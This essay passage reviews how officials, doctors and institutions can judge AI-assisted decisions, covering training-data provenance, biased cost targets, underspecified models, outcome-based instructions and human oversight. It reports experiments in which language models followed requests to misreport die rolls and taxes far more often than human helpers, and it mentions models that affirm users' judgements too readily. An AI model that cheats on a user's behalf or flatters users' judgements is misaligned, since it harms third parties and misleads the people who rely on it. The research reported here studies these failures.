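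Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Three days later, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) cited three sources who said military leaders had held off on ordering the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. The Pentagon had still not published its findings on November 26, according to O'Connor. It is therefore not publicly known which record was out of date, what the software did with it, or whether the officers who approved the target could see the record's age.

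Palantir's statement and the press reports could both be true, because software that works as designed will still produce an outdated target from an outdated record. In that case, a full datasheet for Maven's training data would not have helped the officer, who needed to know when the image was taken, when somebody last confirmed what the building was for, and whether an analyst had objected. Bombing based on old information also predates this software. By the American account, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because databases and maps did not show its current location.

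AI leaves less time for checking. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds or less, though many teams would have worked in parallel. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, said civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies current military tasks. He also said militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm. One such feature would be a display that shows the age of each source beside the target.

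Civilian officials have a legal reason to ask where their inputs came from. Under English law, public bodies are expected to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide. Cordingley (2026), in *AI in local decision-making*, warns that a council may struggle to show it took those steps if it can't explain where key inputs came from. Tracing inputs takes more work when an AI agent searches for documents, summarises them and stores the summaries for later use. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose keeping a "decision–action lineage", a record that runs from the source data through each retrieval and inference to the recommendation, the decision and its effects. A caseworker could use this record to trace a line in a summary back to a document and its date.

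### Models trained on undisclosed data

The case for provenance applies most easily to a model like Douglas County's, with one table of records from known agencies. General-purpose language models learn from trillions of words, mostly from the web, and their developers disclose little about that text. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of a Stanford-led annual assessment, found that companies were most secretive about their training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

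Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) sets stricter criteria for several indicators and covers some companies for the first time, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, so the fall does not mean that the same companies became that much more secretive on the same questions. Even allowing for these changes, a doctor or official who uses one of these models usually cannot find out what data it was trained on.

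The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Providers must name the large public datasets they used, say whether they used data from their own customers or text written by other AI models, and give the latest date on which they collected data. For scraped websites, they must list the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of content taken, with a lower requirement for small companies.

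The collection date is useful to a decision maker. A doctor who sees that it precedes a change in a drug's recommended dose knows to check the model's advice. Most of the other information in the template is too coarse to help. Its middle band for the amount of text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so a provider can tick the same box for datasets that differ up to ten-thousandfold in size. A publisher may be able to use a list of domains to check whether a company copied its site, but a caseworker can't learn from it what text about child abuse the model was trained on, which countries that text came from, or who rated the model's answers during training.

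A few developers publish all their training data. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds passages in that data matching parts of an answer word for word, usually within seconds. A user can see whether a matching passage appeared in a medical journal or a forum. But that passage may not be what led the model to its answer, and wrong claims can have matching passages too.

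When a model's training data is secret, a decision maker can still ask for the documents the model used in the case at hand. A benefits officer might give the model the current regulations and require it to cite the paragraph behind each claim. The officer learns nothing more about where the training data came from, but can check each claim against a dated text.

### Experiments with explanations of training data

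Few experiments have tested whether people judge better when they know where the data came from. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) asked people what they would want to know about training data, then showed them explanations for four imagined systems. The explanations affected how much participants trusted a system and helped them assess whether it was fair. However, participants only gave opinions about the systems and did not have to accept or override a recommendation that might be wrong.

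Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is This AI Trained on Credible Data?*, showed 430 people a prototype classification system with either well-labelled or badly labelled training data. Good labelling made the data seem more credible, which raised people's trust, but not when the system's outputs showed racial bias. The participants sensibly relied on the errors they had seen, but a caseworker who rarely learns how cases turn out knows of few errors.

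People may also miss a flaw in the data even when they are shown the data. Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025), in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, showed people the training photographs for a system that reads facial expressions. In some versions, the happy faces were mostly white and the unhappy faces mostly Black. Most participants noticed no bias, though they were more likely to notice it when the system then made more mistakes with Black faces. Telling participants about the imbalance might have worked better than showing them the photographs, but someone would have had to find the imbalance first.

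The best results for data-centred explanations come from EXMOS, a system that lets healthcare workers improve a prediction model by correcting its training data. Researchers gave one group of users explanations of the data, another explanations of the model, and a third both. *Lessons Learned from EXMOS User Studies* (2023) reports that users with data explanations improved the model's accuracy more than users with model explanations, who struggled despite spending more time on average. Those who had both did best, although they found the work more demanding.

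The task favoured data explanations because the users' job was to repair data, whereas a doctor deciding about one patient cannot change the training set. Still, healthcare workers could use facts about the data to find faults that explanations of the model had not helped them find. Some suggested that the system should also describe how the data had been collected, which its explanations of the training data had left out.

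## The view that stating the desired outcome is enough

A decision maker has to learn something about an AI system to use a datasheet, a test record or a readable model. Advocates of outcome specification think this is unnecessary because the decision maker can state the desired result, let the system find a way to achieve it, and judge the system by what it delivers.

### Directing by results

People already use experts this way. A patient asks a surgeon for a knee that works on stairs and lets the surgeon choose the operation. A homeowner asks a roofer for a roof that keeps out the rain. Neither could supervise the method, and both would probably get a worse result if they tried.

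The person in charge also understands outcomes better than the workings of the model. A head of social services may not know how a model turns 460 predictors into a probability, but can say how much worse it is to miss a child in danger than to investigate a family needlessly. That judgement, which training data cannot supply, determines the threshold for acting.

Prescribing the means restricts a machine to methods that people have already thought of. Nobody can write down complete rules for recognising eye disease in a photograph of a retina, so developers give a learning program thousands of labelled photographs and a measure of success, and the program finds a way to classify them. In this sense, developers produce every trained model by specifying an outcome, which is the training target.

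With generative AI, users describe the result they want and leave out the steps. Jakob Nielsen, a usability consultant, named this "intent-based outcome specification" in *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years* (2023). Early computer users submitted a whole batch of instructions and often collected the printout the next morning. From about 1964, users gave one command at a time and could look at each result before choosing the next. Nielsen asked an image generator for a magazine cover showing a cowboy in a space suit on a planet with two red moons, and had four pictures within seconds. The same job would have taken hundreds of commands in the Photoshop of 2021.

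The idea has since spread to software that acts on its users' behalf. Smashing Magazine's *The Death Of The Button* (2026) describes replacing a ten-click search with a single request for a non-stop flight to Chicago next weekend that costs under $300 and arrives before 5 pm.

In both examples, the user can judge the result on sight. Nielsen disliked the space suits and could ask for another version, and the traveller can read the price and arrival time before paying. But a child-protection supervisor who asks which families have a child in danger gets a ranked list, and can't tell by looking at it whether the ranking is right. People who don't know how the system did the work may find a problem harder to correct, as Nielsen acknowledges, and also harder to notice.

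### Costs in place of health

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These services are expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used commercial tool in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

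The desired outcome was clear, but no database records health need directly, so the developers used each patient's total medical costs in the coming year as a proxy. The tool predicted these costs from the previous year's insurance claims, which included age, sex, diagnoses, treatments, medicines and costs. The developers left out race. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3 percent of scores qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital referred patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles to their own doctors, who received further information about them and considered whether to enrol them.

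Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. At the score for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 percent. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap by swapping healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

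The tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a calibration test against actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may lack transport or time off work, and Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence of discrimination and of Black patients' distrust of the health care system. Patients who get less care cost less, so an accurate forecast of their costs understates how ill they are.

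Cost was a reasonable choice. Sicker patients do cost more on average, insurers record costs carefully, and the programmes exist partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries also used costs to measure accuracy when it evaluated the ten most widely used tools. To see how much the choice mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same data, each to predict a different target, and looked at the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest.

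| What the model predicted | These patients' share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A manager who asked for "the patients with the greatest needs" could have received any of these models. All three picked patients with high costs and many illnesses, but the model that predicted illness selected nearly twice as many Black patients as the one that predicted total costs.

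The doctors in the process corrected little of this. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Selecting the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have given 26.9 percent. Practical matters such as eligibility also affected who joined, so the figures do not measure the doctors' judgement alone. The fault was also hard for doctors to notice, because it appears only when someone compares many patients with the same score, and a doctor considers one patient at a time.

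After the study, the tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the data and the training method but changed the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The researchers continued working with the company without pay and hoped to bring the improvement into a later version.

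The case has since influenced how people define a fair score. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* defines a health care algorithm as unbiased if patients with the same score have the same basic needs. This tool failed that standard even though it was calibrated on costs. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, a US evidence review, screened 11,500 citations and included 58 studies, 41 of which dealt only with ways to reduce bias or disparities.

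A doctor who knows that a score predicts spending has a reason to give less weight to a middling score when a seriously ill patient has rarely managed to see a specialist. Officials also have a legal reason to ask what a model predicts, since a statute may require them to assess something different.

### Many models for one goal

Even a well-chosen target does not determine which model the developers will get. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well in testing. In symbols, the models that meet the goal form a set

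F* = { f : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε }

Here R(f) is the average error of model f on new cases from the same source as the training data, R_min is the lowest error any available model can reach, and ε is a difference too small to matter. The stated goal narrows the choice to F*. The random numbers the computer used to start training may alone determine which member of F* the developers get.

Suppose that in a hospital's old records, every patient who developed kidney injury had an abnormal blood value and was tested at night, while no other patient had an abnormal value or a night test. One model could rely on the blood value and another on the hour of the test, and both would be right in every case used to evaluate them. If the hospital then began testing everybody at night, the first model would still work, but the second would flag every patient. Before that change, a manager who had asked for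 "an accurate prediction of kidney injury" would have had no reason to prefer either model.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in real systems. They trained a model to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs from four types of camera, repeating the last stage of training ten times with different random numbers. They then tested all ten versions on a fifth type of camera, where accuracy varied more between versions than on the ordinary test (p = 0.007). Two versions had almost identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic with the fifth camera could have received either version, and the ordinary test results would not have shown the difference.

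The researchers also trained 15 versions of a model that predicts kidney injury, using the records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. On the main measure of accuracy, all 15 scored between 34.59 and 36.61. The researchers then altered the test records by shifting the time of day and removing blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. These changes should have made little difference to a model that relied on the state of a patient's kidneys. But they altered the risks predicted by two versions that differed only in their random numbers, and affected one far more than the other. Most of the decisions that flipped did so in only one of the two versions, so whether a doctor was warned about a patient could have depended on which version the hospital had installed.

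Employers could face the same problem with software that reads text. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions agreed about equally well with human judges, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. They differed much more in how closely their associations between gender and occupation matched the real share of women in each occupation, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.7.

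These failures differ from the shortcut in the pneumonia X-rays, where knowing the hospital improved the model's test results. When D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the kidney model's inputs, a preliminary test showed no loss of accuracy. So a better model was available, but the training goal did not favor it.

Rudin welcomes the fact that many equally good models exist, because at least one of them is probably readable. But someone who states only the goal may get one of the others, which may fail in ways that nobody has tested. The models that D'Amour and colleagues studied are now old and small, though the problem persisted in the larger of the two image models they tried. They conclude that the result of a stress test (a test under deliberately changed conditions) applies to one trained model and not to the method that produced it. A clinic therefore needs to know whether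 the version it runs has passed a test on the clinic's own cameras, and it needs a new test when the supplier retrains the model.

### Means the person would not have ordered

In *Intent by Discovery*, a later essay, Nielsen compares specifying an outcome to a Viking chief ordering, "get me silver from an English monastery." The chief does not have to mention shields, ships or a raid because the Vikings already know what to do, and he presumably approves of raids. But if a manager tells an AI agent to cut a waiting list, the agent may do it by removing patients who missed one phone call, which the manager might never have ordered.

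Some companies may have seen something similar. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes a ride-sharing algorithm that encouraged drivers to move away to create a shortage and raise fares, and a rent-setting tool that allegedly fixed prices unlawfully. Each system had only a vague goal of making a profit, and probably nobody had told it to cheat.

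People may also prefer vague goals because they can benefit from cheating without asking for it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a standard measure of honesty. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent for a reported one, two cents for a two, and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported a six every time earned 60.

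In the first experiment, with 597 people, one group reported the rolls themselves and the other three had a machine report for them. The machine groups differed only in how people gave their instructions. In the second experiment, with 801 people, those in the machine groups could instead report the rolls themselves. About half gave the task to the machine, whatever the form of instruction, and their results were almost the same as in the first experiment.

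| How people reported or gave instructions | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | Every report matched the roll | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each of the six possible rolls | Every rule gave the true number | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | Chose the set with only true reports | About 50% |
| Set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | Chose "maximize accuracy" | 12–16% |

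The dial is the clearest case of specifying only an outcome. Its setting fixed a total between 35 and 60, and the program changed randomly chosen rolls until they added up to that total. A participant who wanted more money never had to say which rolls to falsify, whereas with written rules they would have had to enter a line such as "if the die shows two, report six".

The dial led to more cheating, but the fall in honesty from 75 percent to 15 percent probably overstates how much more, because only one of the seven positions counted as honest. A person who set the dial at random would have been honest 14 percent of the time, about as often as the participants were. The participants did not choose at random, however, since between a third and a half cheated to the fullest extent, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. New labels that referred only to how far to prioritise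 profit made no difference, and the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong, since people can avoid telling the machine how to do it. That would explain the pattern, but the experiments do not confirm it, because participants' answers to questions about guilt and responsibility showed no clear trend.

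Most people now instruct AI systems in words. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human helper and for a language model. The writers reported that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with written rules. They did not request significantly more cheating from the model than from the human. People may therefore be less tempted to ask for cheating when they state goals in words than when they set a dial, perhaps because they have to spell out more of what they want.

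The larger difference appeared when someone had to carry out the instructions. The 975 human helpers earned five cents for each report that matched what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. Even so, they complied with only 42 percent of the requests for full cheating, while the language model GPT-4 complied with 93 percent. In another test, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 percent of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79 percent.

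Köbis and colleagues repeated the study with a tax task. People earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35 percent of the declared amount to the Red Cross. On average, the 695 participants in the analysis wanted a language model to declare 82.9 percent of their income and a human helper to declare 85.0 percent, a small but statistically significant difference. When told to declare nothing, human helpers complied 26 percent of the time and GPT-4 complied 61 percent of the time.

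These results weaken the comparison with contractors. A homeowner can leave the method to a roofer partly because most roofers would refuse to steal the tiles. Judging contractors by results doesn't fully protect against dishonesty either. In another experiment, people who saw the past reports of humans and machines preferred to have dishonest ones report for them, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

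The researchers also tested three messages meant to stop the models from cheating: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an outright ban ("You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances"). They placed each message either in the operator's background instructions to the model or at the end of the user's request. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, mostly reported honestly after any of the messages. The three newer models mostly kept cheating unless the ban came at the end of the request. In the tax task, the ban at the end of the request again worked best, but the other two messages placed there also led to mostly honest reports, except with Llama 3.3.

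A user who wants the machine to cheat is unlikely to add such a ban, and an operator can add it only after thinking of that particular form of cheating. The stakes in these experiments were also tiny. The researchers ran their tests around the start of 2025, and companies have since released much stronger models, which may comply at different rates. The findings about people are more likely to still hold.

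### Goals with constraints

Advocates of outcome specification can reply that these goals were badly stated. A goal can include constraints, as the flight request did with price, route and arrival time, and people can revise it when they see the results. Nielsen now holds that a usable instruction has to cover the outcome, the constraints on acceptable behaviour, and what the system may do without asking. "Plan my Chicago trip" would also need to specify the budget, the meetings that cannot move, and whether the system may buy the tickets.

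Evidence supports this reply. A new target removed most of the racial bias from the health care tool, and a specific ban reduced cheating. D'Amour and colleagues also expect that adding constraints will often not reduce accuracy. If many models meet the original goal equally well, developers can choose one that also meets a further requirement.

But somebody has to know what to add. Nielsen points out in *Design Changing from Artifact-Production to Intent-Shaping* that a prompt is only a rough first attempt at saying what a person wants. The full intention includes unstated trade-offs and which risks and failures the person would accept. Suppose a hospital manager asks an AI agent to fill a care programme with the patients who would benefit most. To write even a few sensible constraints, the manager would need some facts about the system and its setting.

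| Constraint | What the manager has to know first |
|---|---|
| Rank patients by illness, not by spending | Equally ill patients may receive different amounts of care |
| Keep the ranking the same if staff take a blood test at a different hour | The records include test times, and the model may rely on them |
| Do not edit patients' records or cancel their other appointments | The agent has the access to do both |
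| Draft the invitations, but leave a nurse to send them | The hospital cannot easily withdraw a place once it has offered one |

The manager might think of the last constraint without help. The others depend on facts about the measure, the conditions in which the model will work, and the means available to the agent. A manager who states the desired outcome therefore doesn't need to follow the model's calculation, but still needs to learn about the system.

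A constraint also covers only what its author foresaw. The general appeal to fairness, placed at the end of a request, worked on most of the language models in the tax task, but in the die-roll task the three newer models mostly kept cheating. So the manager could not rely on a line about treating patients fairly. Tests have the same weakness. D'Amour and colleagues found that a model's result on one stress test was often a poor predictor of its result on another, so a model that handles a change in test times may still fail with a new camera.

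To revise a goal, users need evidence that something went wrong. Nielsen observes that users of older software could start without a fully formed goal because they saw the result of every command and could change course. To restore some of this, he suggests that an agent present its plan for approval, summarise its conclusions as it works, and afterwards provide a receipt listing what it changed, what it assumed and what the user can still undo. These proposals are sensible, but they work by telling users how the agent does the task, and stating the desired outcome was supposed to make that unnecessary.

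Confirming that the health care tool had done its task would not have exposed its fault, because its developers had trained it to predict costs and it did. A hospital that checked the scores against later costs would have found them accurate every year. To find the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues needed the tool's inputs, target and scores, along with diagnoses and laboratory results for nearly 50,000 patients. The hospital could have assembled all that, but a doctor deciding whether to enrol one of those patients could not.

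## The view that institutions, not individuals, must hold the knowledge

Neither a doctor nor a caseworker with twelve minutes for each report could have found the bias in the health care tool. Advocates of institutional oversight therefore want an organisation to find a system's faults before asking staff to rely on it. They also think leaving this job to staff does harm, because it makes a bad system look safe and gives the organisation somebody to blame.

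### What one reviewer can find out

Suppose a Douglas County caseworker suspects that children with a score of 20 have a 25 percent chance of removal, not the stated 35 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the caseworker would have to follow about 170 such children for two years. The county could do this from its records and write down the result. But the caseworker would still have to remember it, along with facts about the target and the 460 predictors, and work out within minutes which of these facts mattered for a particular family.

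People who review the work of AI agents may have even less time. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who approves 300 proposals a day from a loan-servicing agent, including some to freeze customers' accounts. Over eight hours without a break, that is 96 seconds per proposal. They call this reviewer a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure without having had the authority or information to prevent it. In their view, the reviewer's approvals show that the oversight was badly designed, and the lender is still accountable for the frozen accounts.

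### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that a person keeps discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these requirements reliably protects people.

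An agency can evade a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Such a ban also doesn't cover many of the most disputed tools, because a person already makes the final decision in most courts and child-protection agencies.

Staff who do have discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges have departed from risk scores more readily, but frequently to detain people the tool recommended releasing. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

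In policies that call for "meaningful" involvement, the word usually means that reviewers should be free to disagree with the system, should understand it and should weigh all the relevant information. Green replies that most reviewers in high-stakes settings are already free to disagree, that there is little experimental evidence that explanations help them catch errors, and that training reduces automation bias without removing it. Agencies also tend to buy a system because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

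Green acknowledges one exception, the child-welfare workers who overrode many wrong scores. They could look up a family's real history and check the score against it. Green's pessimism is probably most justified where the reviewer has no such independent source.

Green also argues that if people cannot catch the errors, requiring them to do so makes matters worse. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But the tool is useful only if it changes some sentences, in which case it has to be good enough to do so. By relying on judges' discretion, the court avoided deciding whether COMPAS was good enough.

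The rule also shifts blame onto frontline staff. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers who used it, with the chief saying that "what failed was a horrible investigation". He had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put the system into use. Given that error rate, someone in charge needed to forbid arrests based on a match alone.

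### Making the agency prove its case

Green proposes requiring an agency to justify a high-stakes system in writing before using it. The agency would first ask whether the use is unacceptable no matter how accurate the system is, as many critics say of police facial recognition. If not, the system's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the system is. To count as trustworthy, a system would have to be open to inspection and have passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, with stricter standards where mistakes do more damage.

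| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy system** | The system decides, alone or with some supervision | People decide, with the system's help only if research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy system** | People decide, with the system's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

If people and the system would work together, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, then with practitioners, and monitoring once the system is in use. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Green bases this requirement on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

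Deciding whether to investigate a family takes a lot of discretion, so Douglas County would have had to show that its teams decide better with the score than without it. The meeting transcripts would not have helped the county's case, because the scores were not significantly associated with the teams' decisions. A trial with a few teams might have shown this before the county introduced the tool.

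Green would leave decisions to people until an agency has evidence for doing otherwise. This is a drawback when people decide badly, and Green cites research in which algorithms predicted more accurately and fairly than public servants. An agency should therefore also measure and report how often its staff make mistakes without the system.

### False assumptions about oversight

The EDPS agrees with much of Green's diagnosis. It lists assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of reviewers, including that a system will hand unusual cases over to a person, that reviewers know when to step in, and that a good reviewer can make up for a bad system.

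The Durham police tool, which officers reportedly tended to follow, illustrates the assumption that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it. The evidence for this deference is thin, since the EDPS relies on a 2019 news article and gives no figure for how often officers disagreed with the tool. The EDPS does cite an external audit of a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed 95 percent of its recommendations. But careful officers would also follow 95 percent of the recommendations if 95 percent were right. An auditor would have to look at what officers did when the tool was wrong.

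Another of the EDPS's British cases concerns the assumption that overseers have the authority to change a system's results. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades according to schools' past results. About 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, which disproportionately affected disadvantaged students. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Ofqual also had an external advisory group, which had no power to alter how it applied the algorithm. The regulator had access to experts but gave them no say, which suggests that moving knowledge from individuals to institutions is not enough.

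Many of the EDPS's practical measures concern the reviewer's working conditions. Organisations should give reviewers enough time, let them override the system without fear of punishment, and include examples of the system's failures in their training. Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the system's. For critical decisions, a second person can check the first reviewer's work, or both can judge the case separately. Airports mix fictional threats in with real X-ray images to keep security staff alert, and a child-protection agency could similarly test its teams with invented reports that carry misleading scores.

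For organisations, the European Data Protection Supervisor also recommends regular external audits, channels for complaints from the people affected, and public evaluation and approval before a system goes into use. When something goes wrong, investigators should ask why the system and its procedures allowed it, not just why the reviewer missed it.

When there are too many decisions to check individually, staff can review a sample. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, ten of them badly wrong, and staff check a random 5 percent. They have about a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one of the ten, and by then the decision has already taken effect. The EDPS therefore suggests checking a larger share of the cases that are risky or in which the system's confidence is low.

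A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers have the same incentives. The EDPS cites a study of 1,400 professionals by the European Commission's research centre, in which staff tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

### Dividing the work

Gaube and colleagues propose splitting oversight into layers. People in the real-time layer judge single outputs, those in the systemic layer watch how the system performs over time, and those in the compliance layer check that it meets legal and contractual requirements. In one of their worked examples, a hiring system transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100 percent. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower applicants' scores.

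| Role | What to watch | What to know | Power to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | Audio quality, transcription errors and accent in one interview | How to assess applicants, and when the score is unreliable | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| Technician | Performance over time, and shifts in scores between groups | How to read technical and fairness measures | Warn the others or stop the scoring |
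| Compliance officer | Problems that the others report | What counts as unfair treatment | Stop the scoring and propose a remedy |

A hiring manager who uses a model to score recorded interviews does not need to understand how the model works. A tool flags bad recordings, and the manager only has to know what the warning means. A technician can see that one group's scores have dropped, which no manager could tell from a single interview. The technician doesn't need to know whether a particular applicant would be good at the job.

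The division creates a risk that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other, which Gaube and colleagues noticed when they filled in their template for the hiring system. They worked through four such examples on paper, which helped them find gaps like this one but could not show that the arrangement prevents harm.

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that listing roles misses how people learn their jobs. On this relational account, professionals develop expertise through dealings with other people, so good oversight depends on relationships among the staff who use a system, between staff and developers, and between staff and the people they decide about. A confident score or fluent paragraph from an AI system may stop a caseworker from asking a colleague for a second opinion. A chatbot may also be a poor substitute for that colleague. Banks cites a study in which leading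 language models affirmed users' judgements 49 percent more often than people did. Staff who work with developers can also help correct datasets and monitor models, so their knowledge can improve the system as well as individual decisions.

Banks predicts these effects on oversight and does not measure them, but identifies something an organisation could lose by accident. If a county replaced its morning team meeting with one caseworker and a score, its list of official overseers might stay the same. Banks wants colleagues to talk, which seems to conflict with the EDPS's suggestion that two reviewers judge a case separately. The reviewers can do both if each records a judgement before the discussion.

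### When everybody knows and nobody stops it

Spreading knowledge across an organisation may leave no one able to stop a wrong decision. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent out false debt notices based on averaged income, is a clear warning. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. It blames ministers of the rival party for ignoring warnings from victims, public servants, community groups and lawyers for almost five years. The scheme ended in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful.

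Australia had institutions that might have intervened. In a passage of its report quoted in the legal magazine QLS Proctor, the commission finds that the scheme was not hindered by the ombudsman, the information commissioner, an appeals tribunal or a legal services office. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* adds that senior officials on fixed-term contracts fear for their jobs, which makes frank advice harder to give.

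Taking choices away from front-line overseers does not make people hold anyone else more responsible, either. In *Don't blame me*, the drone oversight experiment, restricting the overseer's options did not change how much responsibility participants assigned to the AI or its developer.

An organisation can give a named person the authority to halt a system and decide in advance when that person should use it. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, recommends recording who justifies a system's assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. Amsterdam did something like this with Smart Check, a model that used 15 data points to pick out welfare applications for investigation. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city ran a pilot from April to July 2023, had an employee check the model's results, and waited until the pilot ended to decide whether to keep using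 the model. The city then abandoned the project, according to Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

A public body can stop a system, as Amsterdam did, but Amsterdam had an easier choice than Australia. It was ending a trial, while Australian ministers would have had to give up a running scheme they expected to save money. People who do not depend on a system's success therefore need some of the power to halt it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that American agencies build their own capacity to evaluate AI, with inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office auditing them from outside and a central office reviewing the systems with the greatest impact. Robodebt suggests that outside bodies also need the power to suspend a system, or a quick route to a court that can.

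### What the person at the desk still needs

An organisation can work out in advance much of what the bail officer had to discover: what the system predicts, which inputs it uses, how often its scores are right for different groups, and where the threshold is and why. But it cannot know that the defendant has just moved in with a sister opposite the courthouse. The officer has to compare the information the system used with the defendant's actual circumstances, because no one else is in a position to do so.

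According to Universiteit Leiden (2026), Melanie Fink thinks that people are poor at checking the accuracy of AI outputs but can give those affected the hearing they are entitled to. The two tasks overlap, because officials often learn at a hearing that a record is wrong or that the system has missed something.

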